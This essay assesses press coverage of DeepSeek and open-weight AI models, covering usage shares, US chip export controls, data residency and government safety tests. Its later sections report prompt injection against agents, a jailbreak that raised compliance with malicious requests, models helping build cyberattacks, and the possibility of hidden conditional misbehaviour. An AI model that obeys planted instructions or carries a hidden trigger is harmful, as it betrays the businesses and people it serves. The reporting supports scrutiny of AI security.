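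Renting an open model from a cloud company avoids much of this work, but the insurer's letters would again go to outside servers. Meta's launch partners for Muse Spark Open include several such companies.

Mistral sells another solution, which is to supply the engineers itself. Guillaume Lample, its chief scientist, told VentureBeat that a small model can do the job in more than 90% of cases, especially after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the customer's own task). He said that some customers built prototypes with closed models, found them "way too slow and way too expensive", and came to Mistral months later. His account leaves out customers who stayed with a closed model. He also conceded that Mistral's models were "a little bit behind" closed ones. His case for open models is stronger than the one in the V3.1 article because it doesn't depend on equal quality.

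### How the forecast held up

OpenAI released its promised open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Altman acknowledged that competition from Chinese open models had influenced the decision. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, a much stronger model, and kept it closed.

Meta also moved towards a mix of open and closed models, but from the opposite direction. In October 2026 it released the weights of Muse Spark Open under what it called "limited commercial terms", but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Wang still expects open-source AI to dominate the industry. OpenAI, Meta and Baidu all now give away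 some models and withhold their best, which supports Nuñez's prediction of a mixed approach.

American companies have also adopted Chinese open models for everyday work. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the two House committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses its own versions of Qwen on American servers to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and an assistant, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers anything, according to IANS.

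Nuñez's prediction about closed-only businesses has proved much less accurate. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and its quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026, Nolan reported. It did face some pressure on prices, as contractual discounts and the price cuts that came with new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, equal to 3.5% of the third quarter's total. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. However, the loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on high computing costs. Customers have not abandoned Anthropic for free models, though the company may still fail to earn back its enormous commitments.

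Usage data helps explain how open and closed models could both grow so quickly. Vercel's figures come from its gateway, while those from Databricks, a data software company, cover only models it hosts for business customers.

| What the figure measures | Date | Open-weight share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens through Vercel | August 2026 | 56% |
| Estimated spending through Vercel | August 2026 | 14% |
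| Tokens through Vercel | Reported in October 2026 | Over 70% |
| Tokens through Databricks | July 2026 | 7.3% |
| Tokens through Databricks | November 2026 | 30.9% |

The August figures are from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), the October figure is from *Vercel-Index* (heise online, 2026), and the Databricks figures are from *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026). The August shares imply that Vercel's customers paid nearly eight times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. They paid that premium on 44% of their tokens, so they probably didn't think the models were interchangeable. But the average price per token on Vercel fell by 23.2%, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

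Ramp, which manages business expenses, also found that most of its customers' AI spending went to expensive models. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic took 69.5% of that spending in October, up from 67.7% a month earlier. Spending data can miss much of the use of open models, because a company like Airbnb pays the developer nothing and its computing costs may look like any other cloud bill. Ramp's figures are therefore stronger evidence that closed models still sell than that businesses aren't using open ones.

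Observers disagree about what decides a purchase. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost". The premium Vercel's customers paid suggests this is too simple, at least for software developers. Kharazian thinks the deciding factor depends on the job. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, but customer service teams' share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects those teams to rely on cheaper, faster models, and Airbnb already uses Qwen for customer service.

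## Export controls, data and safety

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In his December 2025 VentureBeat article on V3.2, Nuñez argued that DeepSeek had matched the best American models despite limited access to Nvidia's chips, and that its progress "suggests export controls alone cannot halt Chinese AI progress".

### Which chips DeepSeek used

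The claim that DeepSeek had matched American models holds up fairly well against GPT-5, but not against Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek's technical report attributes V3.2's narrower world knowledge to less training compute, which partly explains the gap with Gemini. Nuñez mentioned the plan to use more compute in training next time but left out this cause. It was the report's most relevant detail for an argument about export controls, because Washington wanted the controls to cause exactly this shortage of compute.

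Nuñez also wrote that DeepSeek had reportedly trained the original V3 on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, "hardware since restricted for China export". He didn't explain that Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China for about a year. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explained why in *DeepSeek*, his April 2025 testimony to a House science subcommittee. He said the 2022 rules covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia made the H800 legal to sell by slowing its data exchange, without reducing its processing power. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't ban the H800 until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in that year exceeded $9 billion.

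V3's final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months on 2,000 chips. A company that had bought its H800s in early 2023 could do this legally. V3 is therefore good evidence that the first version of the export controls had a large gap, but much weaker evidence about what a Chinese developer could do without the chips those controls allowed.

DeepSeek may also have had chips that Nvidia was never allowed to sell it. SemiAnalysis, relying on anonymous industry sources, claimed that DeepSeek and its parent company had at least 10,000 H100s, the faster chip from which Nvidia derived the H800. Allen noted that DeepSeek would have a reason to hide them. But many of V3's engineering tricks are best suited to chips with slow connections, which supports DeepSeek's account. Allen concluded that a developer could train a model like V3 on H800s alone, but that DeepSeek might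 still have had other chips.

Nuñez reported that DeepSeek had not disclosed which chips it used for V3.2, which weakens his inference more than he acknowledged. Better enforcement is the obvious remedy if DeepSeek used smuggled chips, but it would achieve less if the company managed with inferior ones.

### Slower, but not stopped

Nuñez's conclusion holds despite these problems, mainly because it is modest. Witnesses at the hearing where Allen testified had already told Congress that export controls alone would not secure the American lead, as Igor Patrick reported in the South China Morning Post. The current dispute is about whether the controls slow China down, and nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without them.

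Allen thinks Chinese industry would have moved faster without the controls. He told CyberScoop that the important question was where it might be "if U.S. policy had been different", and that it might have overtaken its American competitors. A remark by DeepSeek's founder gives this view some support. In written testimony to Congress, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Dmitri Alperovitch quoted the founder as saying that "our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips".

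Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) wrote early that year in *Silent Saboteurs*, a paper for the research firm Rhodium Group, that the "jury is still out" on whether export controls would leave China far behind. American officials expected the effect to become clearer as data centres outside China filled with Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Goujon and her colleagues thought Blackwell would be dominant in those data centres by 2026.

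The gap in hardware is now very large. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's biggest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images to identify the cooling units on its roofs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated how many Huawei chips that power would run. They put its capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and the top of the range is about 12%. Horinger is only one site, but their search of China's main data centre hubs found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it.

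Estimates of total chip production also put Huawei far behind, though they differ on the size of the gap. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei at most 160,000. That is a ratio of at least 43 to one, but it compares a whole country with a single company.

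China's models are not much worse than American ones, even though it has so few chips. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 seems to have come closer in July.

Part of the explanation is that Chinese developers used American chips outside China. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article summarising reporting by The Information, wrote that the vast majority of Moonshot's access to Nvidia chips came from data centres outside China and was vital to training K3. This access was legal. K3 is the best later evidence for Nuñez's view, and it depended on chips that the controls didn't cover.

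The United States has now tried to close that route. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre has needed a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In January, by contrast, the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a chip more powerful than the H100. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported objections from both parties. The term "export controls" has therefore covered several different policies since 2022, and DeepSeek's success under one of them doesn't show whether the others work.

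Chinese developers have also learned from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another's outputs and saves a good deal of research and computing. In 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing the practice much more aggressively in September, Parekh wrote. In October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the American lead could grow to nine months, from between three and six, if distillation became impossible. The estimate comes third-hand from internal discussions.

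Nuñez could not have included these events in a 2025 article, but congressional investigators had alleged in April 2025 that DeepSeek benefited from the outputs of American models and from restricted Nvidia chips. He mentioned neither allegation when he explained how DeepSeek had kept up, though each, if true, offered a different explanation from his.

Another of his articles, *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment*, could easily mislead a reader about chips. VentureBeat credits the story to Nuñez, who also promoted it. In the headline, America is "already losing the AI hardware war to China", but the hardware is robots. Lee told a conference in San Francisco that Chinese companies could build humanoid robots more cheaply because they had better suppliers and because Chinese investors funded robotics while American investors preferred software. He did not say that China was ahead in AI chips, and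 Nuñez's own analysis in VentureBeat listed computing infrastructure among America's "clear advantages". The article is careful, but its headline suggests almost the opposite of its contents about the hardware that export controls cover.

### Where the data goes

In the V3.2 article, Nuñez warned businesses about data residency but did not distinguish DeepSeek's app and API, which send customers' text to China, from self-hosting, which sends no data to DeepSeek.

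The government actions in the article concern DeepSeek's own service and would not have stopped the insurer from running the weights itself. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, declared DeepSeek's transfer of German users' data to China "unlawful" under EU rules and asked Apple and Google to consider blocking the app. Nuñez also reported that Italy had ordered DeepSeek in February to block its app, and that American lawmakers had moved to ban the service from government devices. Goujon and colleagues listed US federal and state governments, South Korea, Australia, Taiwan and India among those that had already limited official use of the app by late February 2025.

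VentureBeat had made the distinction clearly in January 2025, when Cerebras began offering R1 from American data centres. James Wang, a Cerebras executive, told VentureBeat that data sent to DeepSeek's API "gets sent straight to China", and that Cerebras offered the model "without censorship, without data retention". He was right about DeepSeek's API, but he was selling the alternative and was the only person the article quoted.

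VentureBeat was also imprecise about the model Cerebras was offering, calling it a "70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1". Cerebras identified it in its announcement as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. It has about a tenth of R1's 671 billion parameters. VentureBeat's headline said Cerebras had become the world's fastest host for "DeepSeek R1", so a buyer who had read about R1's scores could easily have assumed that Cerebras was serving the model that earned them. The article's performance chart compared the smaller model with GPT-4o and o1-mini, but not with o1, the OpenAI model that R1 had become famous for matching.

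The "without censorship" claim was weaker than the one about data, because moving a model to an American data centre doesn't retrain it. Meyer (2025), in *AI chipmaker Cerebras says it's been 'crushed with demand' for China's DeepSeek*, covered the same launch for Fortune on the same day. He reported that R1 censored itself on topics sensitive to Beijing, at least in DeepSeek's own app, that people had manipulated it into giving dangerous instructions, and that the US Navy had told its staff to avoid it. Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, told him that users should understand the model had a Chinese worldview embedded in it, which is hard to reconcile with what Wang had told VentureBeat.

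Another risk may remain even when a model is hosted in America. Its developer could in principle train it to behave badly only in certain circumstances, and ordinary safety tests might miss this. Goujon and her colleagues raised this as a possible argument for restricting the weights as well as the app, though without evidence that DeepSeek had trained a model this way. By November 2026 the concern had become more prominent in Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the security of Chinese models can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect.

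### Safety testing

Nuñez described the central safety problem with open weights in March 2025, when he covered OpenAI's plan to release an open-weight model. He wrote that people could modify a released model and use it "in ways the original creators never intended", and he quoted Altman's promise to do extra work before the release for that reason. A company that sells a closed model can cut off an abusive customer or fix a fault for everyone at once, but it can do neither for open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

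He didn't raise the problem when writing about DeepSeek. The V3.2 article covers privacy regulators and national security, but not whether the model refuses dangerous requests or resists manipulation. VentureBeat's August article on V3.1 doesn't discuss misuse, security or censorship. The Lee article comes closest, because Nuñez quoted Lee's fear of AI "being used by bad people to do terrible things" and of companies racing to release products with exploitable holes. Lee's own company releases open models, but the article doesn't address whether they add to the danger.

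Two months before V3.2 came out, the US government published tests of its predecessors. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, compared R1, its May update and V3.1 with the American models GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, both public and private.

The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. DeepSeek did much worse on security. CAISI tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using other software, by planting malicious instructions in the material they handled. Agents running on the R1 update, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running on leading American models. If the insurer let an agent read its post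 and send replies, a fraudster could hide such an instruction in a letter. CAISI also used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's refusals. The R1 update then answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

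CAISI's cost comparison conflicts most directly with the articles. One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. VentureBeat's 68-fold saving can also be true, because it comes from comparing V3.1 with Opus 4, while CAISI looked for an American model that did the same work cheaply. CAISI's method is closer to what a sensible buyer would do.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had a political interest in the result. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced it as proof that "American AI dominates" and called the models it was compared with "adversary AI". That is a reason to read the summary warily, especially its choice of which ratios to put first, but a weaker reason to dismiss the measurements, since CAISI later published results that favoured DeepSeek. In May 2026, it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4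 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

The V4 Pro evaluation also showed how much a model's standing depends on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek rated V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, while CAISI rated it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. In the table, the first three tests are public, and the last three don't appear in DeepSeek's report.

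| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025, school mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, security exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated) |

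CAISI had committed to its set of tests beforehand, so it didn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. Readers of Nuñez's V3.2 article had only DeepSeek's scores, so they couldn't see a gap like this.

CAISI published no security or censorship results for V4 Pro, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek has fixed the weaknesses of 2025. Tests of other Chinese open-weight models suggest that safeguards remain uneven. In July, CAISI (2026) called the results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 "mixed", partly because the model would help develop cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 also helped develop them, without resistance. But K3 was much worse at such attacks than the leading American models, which limits the harm for now.

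Nuñez couldn't have included safety tests of V3.2 in a launch-day story, because nobody had run them yet. VentureBeat's V3.1 article also appeared a month before CAISI's evaluation. But the results for earlier DeepSeek models had been public for two months when he wrote about V3.2, and he left them out. The same article mentions regulators' decisions from February and June, so he was willing to give readers some history. A deadline didn't stop Meyer from reporting R1's weaknesses in January. V3.2 might have been safer than its predecessors, but a company about to connect the model to its email would have wanted to know that the last DeepSeek models tested were so easy to hijack.
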